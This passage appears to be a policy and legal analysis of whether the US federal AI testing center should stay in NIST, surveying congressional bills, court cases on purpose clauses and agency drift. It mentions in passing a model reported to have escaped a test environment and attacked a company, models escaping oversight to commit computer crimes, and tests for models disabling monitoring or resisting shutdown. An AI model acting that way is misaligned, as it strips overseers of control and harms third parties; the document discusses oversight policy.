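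Some supporters make the two aims easier to reconcile by narrowing what counts as safety. In March 2025, Brookings dismissed fears of out-of-control AI as "science fantasy" that distracted policymakers, and it would have limited the agency's work to risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited this "loss of control" as a sign of how urgent the center's mission had become.

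The argument also depends on people being able to see the test results. Secret results may help a developer fix a model, but they can't help a cautious buyer decide which model to trust. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August 2026. The clearest counterexample would be if the center found a serious danger in a leading American model and officials suppressed the finding to protect the company's sales.

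### A first step or a substitute

ARI wants codification to lead to compulsory testing. Another House bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would also codify the center. In *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, MacKenzie quoted Carson praising the bill but warning that mandatory testing had to come next and that Congress should not use the bill to justify overriding state AI laws. The Federation's memo asks the White House to study whether the center needs subpoena powers and a right of access to models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further, proposing to bar the release of any model that fails a mandatory review. It also argues for more funding, which usually accompanies calls for codification, because such a review would need a well-funded center even if private organizations did the testing.

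Cantwell has moved toward this group. In February 2026 she promoted voluntary standards. By July she was arguing against letting companies certify themselves, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her October framework, set out in the Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST write enforceable standards and an independent auditor check each covered model before release. The penalties are undecided. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said they could be civil or criminal.

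Others see voluntary testing as enough. Hammond said the Senate bill, with its voluntary standards, gets the federal role "exactly right". Ball and Frazier hope that voluntary tests will keep mandatory ones "off the table", and the James Madison Institute warns that any administration could turn a compulsory checkpoint into a political weapon. Both analyses hold that the center already has the authority it needs for voluntary work, so neither calls for codification. The trade groups' endorsements do not show what the groups would accept later, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to a broader draft with compulsory audits and penalties of $1 million per violation.

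Obernolte does not fit either group. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward*, he describes the center as supplying a "regulatory toolbox" to agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which already authorizes medical devices that use AI. He would pair this with limits on state regulation. In July 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not committed to keeping the center in NIST, since his earlier draft with Representative Lori Trahan would have moved it elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

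The argument about access divides these supporters more than the other three arguments do. If NIST wrote binding standards, as Cantwell proposes, companies would again have the reason for caution that NIST's weakness is supposed to remove. In H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte keeps the center free of enforcement powers and puts the companies' duties in a separate law. Companies would have reason to treat the center differently from a regulator only if its findings could not easily become evidence in an enforcement case.

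## The case for housing the body elsewhere

Some critics of housing the body at NIST expect the agency to skew AI testing in industry's favor. Others object that NIST cannot compel companies to act, so even a center devoted to safety would be powerless when it mattered most. Another concern is that NIST could lose its reputation for neutral measurement in a political fight over AI. A bill that addresses one of these concerns can leave the others unresolved or make them worse.

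### A laboratory told to help industry will choose work that helps industry

The complaint about NIST's purposes is that they influence which tests the center runs. The center lacks the resources to run every test, so its managers have to defend their choices to a Director and a Secretary who run NIST under the 1988 purposes. They can easily defend a project that helps American firms sell, but a study of whether models resist being switched off is harder to defend because section 271 contains so little about public safety.

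Commercial aims could also affect what the center publishes. A report that a Chinese model is easy to hijack helps American companies, while a report that the leading American model disables its own monitoring could reduce its developer's sales. The officials who would have to approve the second report are supposed to help that developer compete. Without falsifying any results, managers could fund the comparison with China first and send the report on the American model back for another round of review. After a few years, the researchers who had come to study loss of control would probably have left.

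A new Secretary could now reverse all of this without asking Congress. But if Congress codified the center within the NIST Act, where the 1988 purposes apply by default, the law would permanently support a tilt toward industry that could otherwise be temporary.

This argument is reconstructed from the statute and from how agencies set priorities, rather than taken from a particular author's published work. Its weakest step is the assumption that the statute's purposes lead the center to favor commercial work. The Biden administration created a safety institute under the same section 271 that now governs its renamed successor, so officials with different aims have worked under it. A Secretary who wants the center to help industry can direct it to do so regardless of the statute's purposes, and section 271 mainly makes that decision easier to justify. The argument would be much stronger if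 the center kept favoring commercial work under a Secretary who wanted the opposite.

The case for moving the center also supports a simpler remedy. Congress could leave the center in NIST and write separate purposes for it, as it partly did for NIST's other AI work in section 278h-1.

### A body that cannot compel anything cannot protect the public

The complaint that NIST lacks power has many more declared supporters. On September 14, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, 20 organizations set out the least they would accept in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published. Signatories include consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, the Institute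 for Family Studies, and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Five individuals also signed, including New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

The signatories wanted Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They also asked for compulsory, independent evaluations before a company deploys a model, even for internal use, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They cited that summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They wrote that the companies' voluntary disclosures were a step forward but went only as far as the companies allowed.

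The letter does not mention NIST or the center, so applying it to them requires a small inference. If Congress gave the center a purpose clause about safety but no new powers, a company could still refuse to share a worrying model.

A powerless body can still protect people whenever its testers find a flaw that a developer is willing to fix, so the claim that it cannot protect anyone is too strong. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order an airline to adopt its recommendations, but few people think its investigations are useless. Unlike the center, however, the board can compel evidence. A more defensible claim is that voluntary testing fails when a company has the most to hide.

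People can also support binding powers without wanting a different host. ARI signed the letter, but it had campaigned in 2024 to codify the institute inside NIST, and Senator Cantwell wants NIST itself to write enforceable standards. Critics who want a different host must also explain why NIST shouldn't hold those powers, and NIST's supporters supply a reason. They think companies confide in NIST because it cannot punish them. If they are right, Congress has a good reason to give any power to punish to another body.

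### Contested work could damage NIST

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024), Keegan McBride, then a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, was more worried about NIST than about the AI body. McBride attributed NIST's success to keeping politics out of science. New proposals would have NIST evaluate particular AI systems, which would give interest groups a reason to lobby for the results they wanted. NIST could then lose its standing as a scientific authority at home and abroad.

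McBride thought the damage had already begun. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that NIST employees had threatened to resign after Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the institute. The employees reportedly feared for NIST's objectivity because of Christiano's connections to effective altruism, a movement in which many regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor and critic of the movement, complained that the government had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios". McBride added that NIST was short of money and that the controversy might make this worse.

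Anonymous threats to resign are weak evidence of lasting harm, and NIST has judged particular products before, in its facial recognition rankings. But AI testing involves more money and stronger feelings, and the pressure can come from more than one side. When McBride wrote, the institute's critics thought it was too concerned with catastrophe. A center that published comparisons to promote American models would also put NIST's neutrality at risk. The worry would be much more serious if foreign laboratories or standards committees began to distrust NIST's unrelated work because of what the AI center had published.

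McBride thought the institute had a role and that NIST was probably a good home for it, provided that politics did not take over. He did not ask Congress to move it. A more pessimistic reader could accept his account of the danger and conclude that the institute should leave NIST.

The remedies for these complaints conflict. If Congress gave NIST the power to block models, that would give the coalition much of what it requested in its letter but greatly increase the danger McBride described, because any company whose product NIST blocked would have a motive to attack the measurements. If Congress put the power in a new office and left the testing in NIST, that would protect NIST from some of that pressure. But the new office would depend on tests NIST had chosen, so any bias toward industry in those choices would carry over into the office's decisions.

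### Where the proposals would put the power

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put binding powers outside NIST, though it is unclear whether one draft would do so. Most of the proposals would still use the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Where the office would sit | Who would appoint its head | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, December 2024 | Commerce, outside NIST | The President, with Senate approval | An Under Secretary could ban a model's deployment, and the Secretary could change that decision |
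| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | No separate head; the Secretary of Energy would run the program | Developers would have to take part in testing before they could deploy |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce, outside NIST | The Secretary of Commerce | An Under Secretary would write rules and license auditors; the Secretary could suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | New regulator in Commerce | Unclear | The government could block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
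| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | New regulator in Commerce | Unclear | The government could refuse to approve a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce; the center's place within it is unclear | Unclear | The center could impose binding requirements, and the Secretary could block a release |

### An office for weapons and cyber risks

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is the earliest of these bills and the most precise about how its office would work. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced it two weeks before the 2023–2025 Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

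The proposal would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety, who would have needed national security experience. The office would design a test for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would first establish how capable a person is of creating a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The test would then measure whether the model increased that ability.

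The bill required a developer to run the test before deployment and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review, ask for more material and decide within 90 days whether the developer had done enough to reduce the danger. If not, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. Anyone who knowingly defied the ban faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish before deploying, although it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation.

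The office's four purposes were to oversee those risks, lead other agencies in carrying out the law, check that models complied and report to Congress on new dangers. Romney and his colleagues left helping American companies out of these purposes and put it in a separate statement, in which Congress would declare that the government should address extreme risks and also ensure that domestic industry could keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. If purposes influence an agency's choices, these suited a safety body better than those in section 271.

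However, the bill covered much less than a safety mission would. It barred the Under Secretary from requiring tests for risks other than helping someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so a model that deceived its developer or switched off its own monitoring could still pass. The office could study unforeseen dangers every two years and report on them, but it could not ban a model because of them. Relocating the body would have given the government a strong security regulator but left companies mostly responsible for preventing loss of control.

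Under the bill, NIST would have kept the AI Safety Institute. NIST's Director would have been allowed, but not required, to offer advice and technical help through the institute to developers and to the new office. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

### Leaving the Commerce Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would take the work out of Commerce and have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and give the testers what they needed, which could include a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They could not deploy a system unless they complied. The bill would not require a system to pass the evaluation, but it would require the Secretary to propose permanent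 oversight to Congress.

The program is broader than Romney's in that it would cover scenarios in which people lose control of a system. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley and Blumenthal consider the attention to extreme scenarios a strength, while the White House warns that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country's position against China. In September 2026, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

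The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has the classified knowledge that some of these tests require. The center now gets that knowledge through its interagency task force. A program in the Energy Department would also not be bound by the 1988 purposes or answer to the Secretary of Commerce. But it would have to recruit its own AI specialists or take the center's, and it would start without the testing agreements that the center has spent two years building.

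Other bills would give AI powers to different departments. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

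### An Under Secretary created in a definition

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan again chose Commerce in the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance identifies the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) divides power between two officials.

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, including minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish and the conditions for licensing private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Under Secretary. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that determine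 which companies the law covers but could not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of that risk. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

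The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than Romney's. It includes a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by evading the control of its developer or user. Auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced such risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Much would depend on how generously people estimated the benefits. A Commerce Department eager for American companies to lead could license auditors who use optimistic methods, which would let commercial aims back in even though the definition doesn't mention competitiveness.

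Critics of the July text objected that it barely creates the office on which everything else depends. Item 21 of the definitions introduces the Under Secretary and adds only that the Secretary "shall" make the appointment. None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary establishes an office, authorizes money for it or gives it special hiring authority. The Under Secretary could charge developers the cost of registering them, but that would not pay for the rest of the work. Yet this official would have 180 days to complete three sets of regulations.

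The sponsors had earlier drafted a stronger role for the center. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes a version that would have formally established the center in the Commerce Department, with a Director appointed by the Secretary. It would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, wider power to charge fees, and salaries above the normal federal scale for technical experts. The center would also have licensed the auditors. The July bill gave that job to the new Under Secretary, and Trahan's summary of that bill does not mention the center.

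The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the draft than to the idea of an Under Secretary, since Congress could add money and a proper establishment section in a page or two. How the Under Secretary is appointed matters more. Senators could have asked Romney's Under Secretary at a confirmation hearing for promises about how the office would use its powers, while the July bill's would need only the Secretary's approval. An official who owes the job to the Secretary alone is less likely to give the Secretary an unwelcome finding about a major American company.

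### Three bills at the end of 2026

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, although the two were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. By then, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had turned their outline of the SAFE AI Act into a discussion draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found a similar structure in all three bills, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a government power to block dangerous models. Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, none would override stronger state laws.

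They differ in how much the government would decide. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the first demand in the September letter. Schiff would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for evaluations. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The White House's AI task force had just given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so a body outside NIST already has some power to direct these companies without a statute.

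Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would have federal evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

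The draft gives the center itself binding powers. One goes well beyond testing, allowing the center to require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into developing them. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

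It is unclear whether the center would remain in NIST under this draft. The sponsors' November announcement mentions neither NIST nor the center. Hashim and colleagues describe a new regulator in the Commerce Department and also mention powers for the center by name. This is equally consistent with moving the center directly under the department and with leaving it in NIST, which is part of the department. They do not report who would appoint the regulator's head under any of the three bills.

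If the center stayed in NIST, a laboratory with almost no power over private firms would gain authority over the pace of AI development, and companies would have good reason to treat its testers as regulators. McBride's fear for NIST's neutrality would also be far better founded than it was in 2024. If the center moved, the 1988 purposes would no longer apply to it by default, but NIST would lose its AI testers, and the center would lose whatever trust it gets from NIST's name.

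### A new office would still answer to the Secretary

Any proposal that keeps the body within Commerce leaves it in a department whose organic statute requires it to foster and promote the country's foreign and domestic commerce. An office outside NIST would not be bound by the purposes that Congress wrote for the laboratory, but it would still answer to a Secretary whose job is to promote trade.

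The bills support this. Under Romney's bill, the Under Secretary could ban a model, but the developer could appeal to the Secretary, who had 90 days to "confirm or change" the decision. The bill set no standard for that choice beyond what the Secretary considered appropriate. In the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and only the Secretary can issue emergency orders. According to Trahan's summary, no federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through those orders. A Secretary who withheld an order to protect an American company's lead would therefore prevent every other department from acting on those grounds.

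Both designs also make it easier to challenge a restriction than a failure to restrict. A developer could appeal a ban under Romney's bill. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Romney's bill gave nobody a right to appeal when the Under Secretary let a dangerous model through, and Trahan's summary describes no such right either. Protection against arbitrary orders is reasonable, since a mistaken suspension could cost a company a lot of money. But it gives a Secretary who is unsure a reason not to restrict a model, because only a mistaken restriction leads to a lawsuit.

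The Commerce Department promotes trade, but it also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which stops American companies from making some profitable exports. The department can therefore house officials who refuse permission. However, the bureau mostly restricts what foreigners can buy, and an order to withhold an American AI model from American customers would be a harder test of the department's independence. A separate office would have other advantages over the present center, including purposes of its own. In Romney's version, it would also have a head whom senators had questioned, and it would report to Congress each year on the outcome of its reviews. A Secretary could still overrule such an office, but would find it harder to do so unnoticed.

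Only moving the body to another department, or to a new one, would take the decision away from the Secretary of Commerce. The new host would have its own interests, and it would need people who can test frontier models, many of whom now work at NIST. Congress has separated promotion from safety in other industries, and the records of those agencies are better evidence of whether a move would help than bills that have never taken effect.

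## Whether a statement of purpose controls what an agency does

People arguing over where the center belongs assume that a statute's purposes affect what an agency does. If they do, the 1988 purposes could pull AI testing toward industry, and a new safety purpose could protect it. Judges use purpose clauses to interpret other parts of a statute but almost never to make an agency choose different work, so much of a clause's influence depends on officials, committees and staff.

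### How judges use findings and purposes

Congress writes findings or purposes into most of its longer laws. Shobe (2019), in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, counted them in about 21 percent of the 6,680 bills that became law between 1985 and 2011, and in 63 percent of those with 20 pages or more. Political staff usually write them in plain language, although Congress's drafting lawyers advise leaving such material to committee reports. Both chambers vote on the clauses and the President signs them, so they are as much a part of the law as any other section.

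Judges have used statutory findings and statements of purpose inconsistently. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court held that disability law did not protect would-be pilots whose glasses fully corrected their eyesight. It relied mainly on a finding in the law that some 43 million Americans had disabilities, since a count that included everyone with glasses would have been far higher. Congress changed the findings in 2008 and expressly rejected the ruling. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Court held that "actual damages" for a privacy violation did not include emotional distress. The majority never mentioned that one of the statute's stated purposes was to make agencies liable for "any damages" they caused willfully.

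Stack (2019) sees a more regular pattern, arguing in *The Enacted Purposes Canon* that for almost a century the Court has used enacted purposes to reject readings that would defeat them. *King v. Burwell* (2015) concerned whether people could get tax credits for health insurance bought on a federal exchange, when the statute referred to an exchange "established by the State". The Court allowed the credits, partly because the stricter reading would have wrecked the insurance markets that Congress's findings described as a goal.

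Stack explains the logic with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule against sleeping in a train station applies to a commuter who dozes between trains. If the rule includes its purpose, to stop people from using the station as a hotel, it no longer applies to the commuter. The purpose changes what the rule prohibits, but it doesn't require the station's staff to do anything.

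Shobe and Stack disagree about how faithfully courts have followed enacted purposes, but their dispute matters little for the AI center. Even Stack accepts that a purpose clause cannot require an agency to do anything in particular, and that an agency need not pursue a purpose as far as possible. His appendix of examples includes section 271, which is broad enough to cover both safety tests and comparisons with Chinese models.

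Purpose clauses have more force against regulators. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, in part because the decision conflicted with the statute's purpose of making cars safer. Insurers could challenge the decision because the agency had to cancel a formal rule. The AI center makes no rules, and its Director could change its direction by reassigning a few researchers by email.

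### A specific duty and a general purpose

Under an old maxim of interpretation, the specific governs the general. The Supreme Court applied it in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), a bankruptcy case, holding that a general purpose of protecting lenders could not override the particular method of protection that Congress had chosen. Stack thinks this misuses the maxim. In his view, the maxim settles conflicts between provisions that require, permit or forbid something, and a purpose clause does none of these.

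On either view, NIST's competitiveness purpose would not excuse the center from a clear duty. If Congress ordered the center to test whether models resist being shut down, the Director could not refuse on the ground that the results might hurt American sales.

A statement of purpose matters more when a duty is vague. Suppose Congress told the center to assess "significant risks" from AI. Under section 271, an official could plausibly include the risk that Chinese models overtake American ones. That reading would be much harder to defend if Congress wrote a separate clause stating that the center's only purpose was to prevent harm to people. Such a clause would therefore give the center some legal protection, but only where Congress had also written a duty or power for the clause to clarify.

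Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may still learn from the agency's reasoning. A Secretary's view of "significant risks" therefore carries less weight in court than it did, and the purposes Congress enacted may carry more. Stack wrote before *Loper Bright*, but he argued that courts should use enacted purposes the same way whether or not they deferred to agencies.

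*Loper Bright* did not give judges control over an agency's priorities. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that can do so. Congress used that word in section 272, which authorizes the actions "necessary and appropriate" to accomplish NIST's purposes. A judge can decide for herself whether loss-of-control testing falls within those purposes. But if both that testing and a comparison with Chinese models do, the decision gives her no basis for choosing between them.

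### Why priorities are hard to challenge

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. The Court left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's statutory responsibilities.

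In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to spending. The Indian Health Service had paid for a program for disabled Indian children in the Southwest out of the lump sum Congress appropriated each year. In 1985, it ended the program to put the resources into a nationwide effort. The Court held unanimously that judges may not review how an agency divides a lump sum, as long as the money goes to objectives the statute permits.

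The facts of *Vigil* closely resemble the AI center's situation. The children's program had between 11 and 16 employees and no statute of its own. The Service told Congress about the program repeatedly, and in 1982 a House committee said it was pleased with the program's "continued success". None of this created a legal obligation, because Congress had not written the program into a statute. The Court also noted that Congress had used appropriations acts to restrict the Service's spending in other ways, including on leasing buildings, so it knew how to limit the Service when it wanted to.

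In *Vigil*, the Court relied on a tradition of leaving such decisions to agencies. Lawrence (2024) argues that no such tradition existed, and says the government's lawyer first made the argument from tradition explicitly in rebuttal at the oral hearing. The rule is still law, however, and a Director's lawyers could rely on it.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage certain land. Congress had told the Bureau to manage that land without impairing its suitability as wilderness. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that when an agency fails to act, judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, so they cannot enforce a duty to reach a broad goal by whatever means the agency chooses.

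The Bureau had also written in a plan that one area "will be monitored", but the Court refused to enforce that statement because it saw the plan as a set of priorities that depended on funding and other needs. It worried that judges who enforced broad mandates would end up running agencies day to day. One broad mandate it cited was a law requiring officials to manage a New Orleans park to preserve knowledge of the history of jazz. A law requiring the center to "promote the safety of AI" would be about as hard to enforce.

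A challenger also needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court could probably remedy it. Someone who fears that an untested model will escape control shares that fear with the rest of the public. Because the center cannot order a developer to fix anything, the plaintiff would also have to show that a test would have found the danger and that the company would then have acted voluntarily.

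Congress can make standing easier to establish by giving people a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue because they had been denied information they believed election law required an organization to disclose. But in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court was skeptical of plaintiffs who could not show that missing information had affected them. A hospital choosing a model would probably have a better case for standing than a citizen who only wanted to read the results.

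### When a director stops testing for loss of control

Suppose the center has a program that tests whether models disable their monitoring or resist shutdown. A new Director cancels the program and reassigns its staff to compare American and Chinese models. If a nonprofit that used the published results to advise hospitals sues, its chances depend on what Congress has written.

**With no statute for the center**, the nonprofit would almost certainly lose. Section 278h-1 permits such research but does not require it. *Vigil* protects the decision to spend the money elsewhere if the new work is also lawful, and section 271 gives the Director an easy argument that it is. The center's appropriation for fiscal 2026 would not help either, because Congress wrote "up to", which sets a ceiling. Congress can protect an activity by requiring an agency to spend "not less than" a stated sum on it, as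 the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Discretion to Manage Appropriated Funds* explains.

**With a duty to "measure risks"**, the nonprofit would have a better argument but probably get the same result. After *Loper Bright*, a judge could decide independently that "risks" includes loss of control. But the Director would answer that the center still measures risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that Congress never required it to measure every risk every year. Under *Norton*, the judge could not order a better overall program. The nonprofit might do better if the Director stopped measuring risks altogether, because it could argue that the center had abandoned its statutory responsibilities. A competent Director would avoid that by keeping a small project going.

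The nonprofit could win if the law required the center to run and publish named tests by a set date. For example, a law might require the Director, by June 30 each year, to test every frontier model available to the center for attempts to disable monitoring or resist shutdown, and to publish the results. Each test and report would be a discrete action required by law, so a judge could order the center to do the work if the Director missed the deadline. The nonprofit would also have a plausible claim to standing, because it would have been denied information that Congress told the center to publish and that the nonprofit needed for its own work.

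Even then, the judge could not demand a good test. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a 1996 law that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A judge could have ordered the Commission to issue them but could not have dictated what they contained. A reluctant Director could run each test a few times with poor tools, find nothing and publish a two-page report. Congress could make this harder by requiring the center to disclose how many attempts it made and to have outside experts review the test design. Writing detailed tests into the law would be unwise, because models change faster than Congress amends laws.

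The duty would also depend on the center's access to models. If developers withheld theirs, a Director could comply by testing the few still available. A court order could not supply money that Congress had not appropriated, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the commercial life of the models. The duty would probably help most before any lawsuit, when the center's lawyers told the Director that canceling the program would be illegal.

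### Influence outside court

Lawyers inside an agency consider the limits of its authority far more often than judges do, including whether it can lawfully pay for a project. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes the Purpose Statute, a law that restricts appropriated money to the purposes for which Congress provided it. A purpose clause that mentions safety helps a manager persuade a cautious lawyer that a safety project qualifies, but it doesn't help much against another manager who wants the same money for another lawful project.

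The same difference matters when NIST has to defend its budget requests to the Commerce Department, the White House budget office and Congress. A manager with a legal duty to publish named tests can warn that a cut would make NIST break the law, while a manager who can cite only a statement of purpose has to argue that the work is valuable, as every other manager at NIST will.

Congressional committees can punish an agency for choices that no court would review. They can hold hearings, delay the agency's other requests or cut its funding for the next year. In *Vigil*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may suffer politically. A committee could rescue a canceled testing program even without a statute for the center, if enough of its members cared. If most of the committee approved of the cancellation, a purpose clause would do little to change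 their minds.

Auditors give those committees evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can compare what an agency did with what Congress told it to do. They can easily establish whether the center published its results by June 30, but whether it "promoted safety" is largely a matter of opinion, and an official could dispute their finding without much embarrassment.

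A statement of purpose may most directly affect the people who do the work. Shobe lists federal agencies among the audiences for findings and purposes, which can guide officials even when nobody plans to sue. A researcher who believes the center exists to find dangerous behavior may propose different tests from one who believes it exists to help American firms, and may object more firmly when a manager cancels them. The stated purpose can also affect who applies to work there.

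In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies put less energy into tasks that do not fit their staff's shared sense of mission. But he traced that sense to founders, professional training and early experience more than to the wording of statutes. The habits of a measurement laboratory may influence NIST's scientists more than a list of purposes from 1988.

### Entrenchment and two kinds of drift

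Political scientists' leading theory of why legislators try to bind agencies in advance comes from two papers by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). It starts from the premise that correcting an agency afterward is hard, even when most members of Congress dislike what the agency has done.

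Suppose the center's work is rated on a scale from 0, only safety testing, to 10, only helping industry, and that the House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the President 7. They pass a law intended to produce 5, but a new Director moves the center to 7. The House and Senate would both prefer to return to 5, but the President vetoes their bill, and the center stays at 7 unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. If the Director had chosen 9, all three would have preferred 7 and could have agreed on a new law. The Director can thus choose anything between 3 and 7, and that range grows as the politicians disagree more.

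McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators try to prevent this kind of drift by officials through an agency's structure and procedures. Legislators can decide whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and how much notice it must give before changing course. These rules slow officials down and warn the groups that won the original bargain. One such rule required NIST's Director to notify committees before revising the 1988 reorganization plan. A comparable rule for the AI center might require the Director to explain publicly why a test was ending and then wait two months before doing so.

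Such procedures do not always favor the people Congress meant to help. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Steven Balla tested the theory on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. He found little sign that the public comment process favored the doctors who were supposed to benefit. A notice rule for the center might likewise be most useful to AI companies, which can afford lawyers to read every notice.

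Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that the members who pass a law also have to worry about later majorities, which may want something different and may push the agency toward it. Some protections against drift by officials make this drift by later majorities worse. If a committee supervises the center closely, the next committee inherits the same controls. If Congress gives the center's head a fixed term and an independent source of money, later majorities have less influence over the center, but a bad Director also becomes harder to correct.

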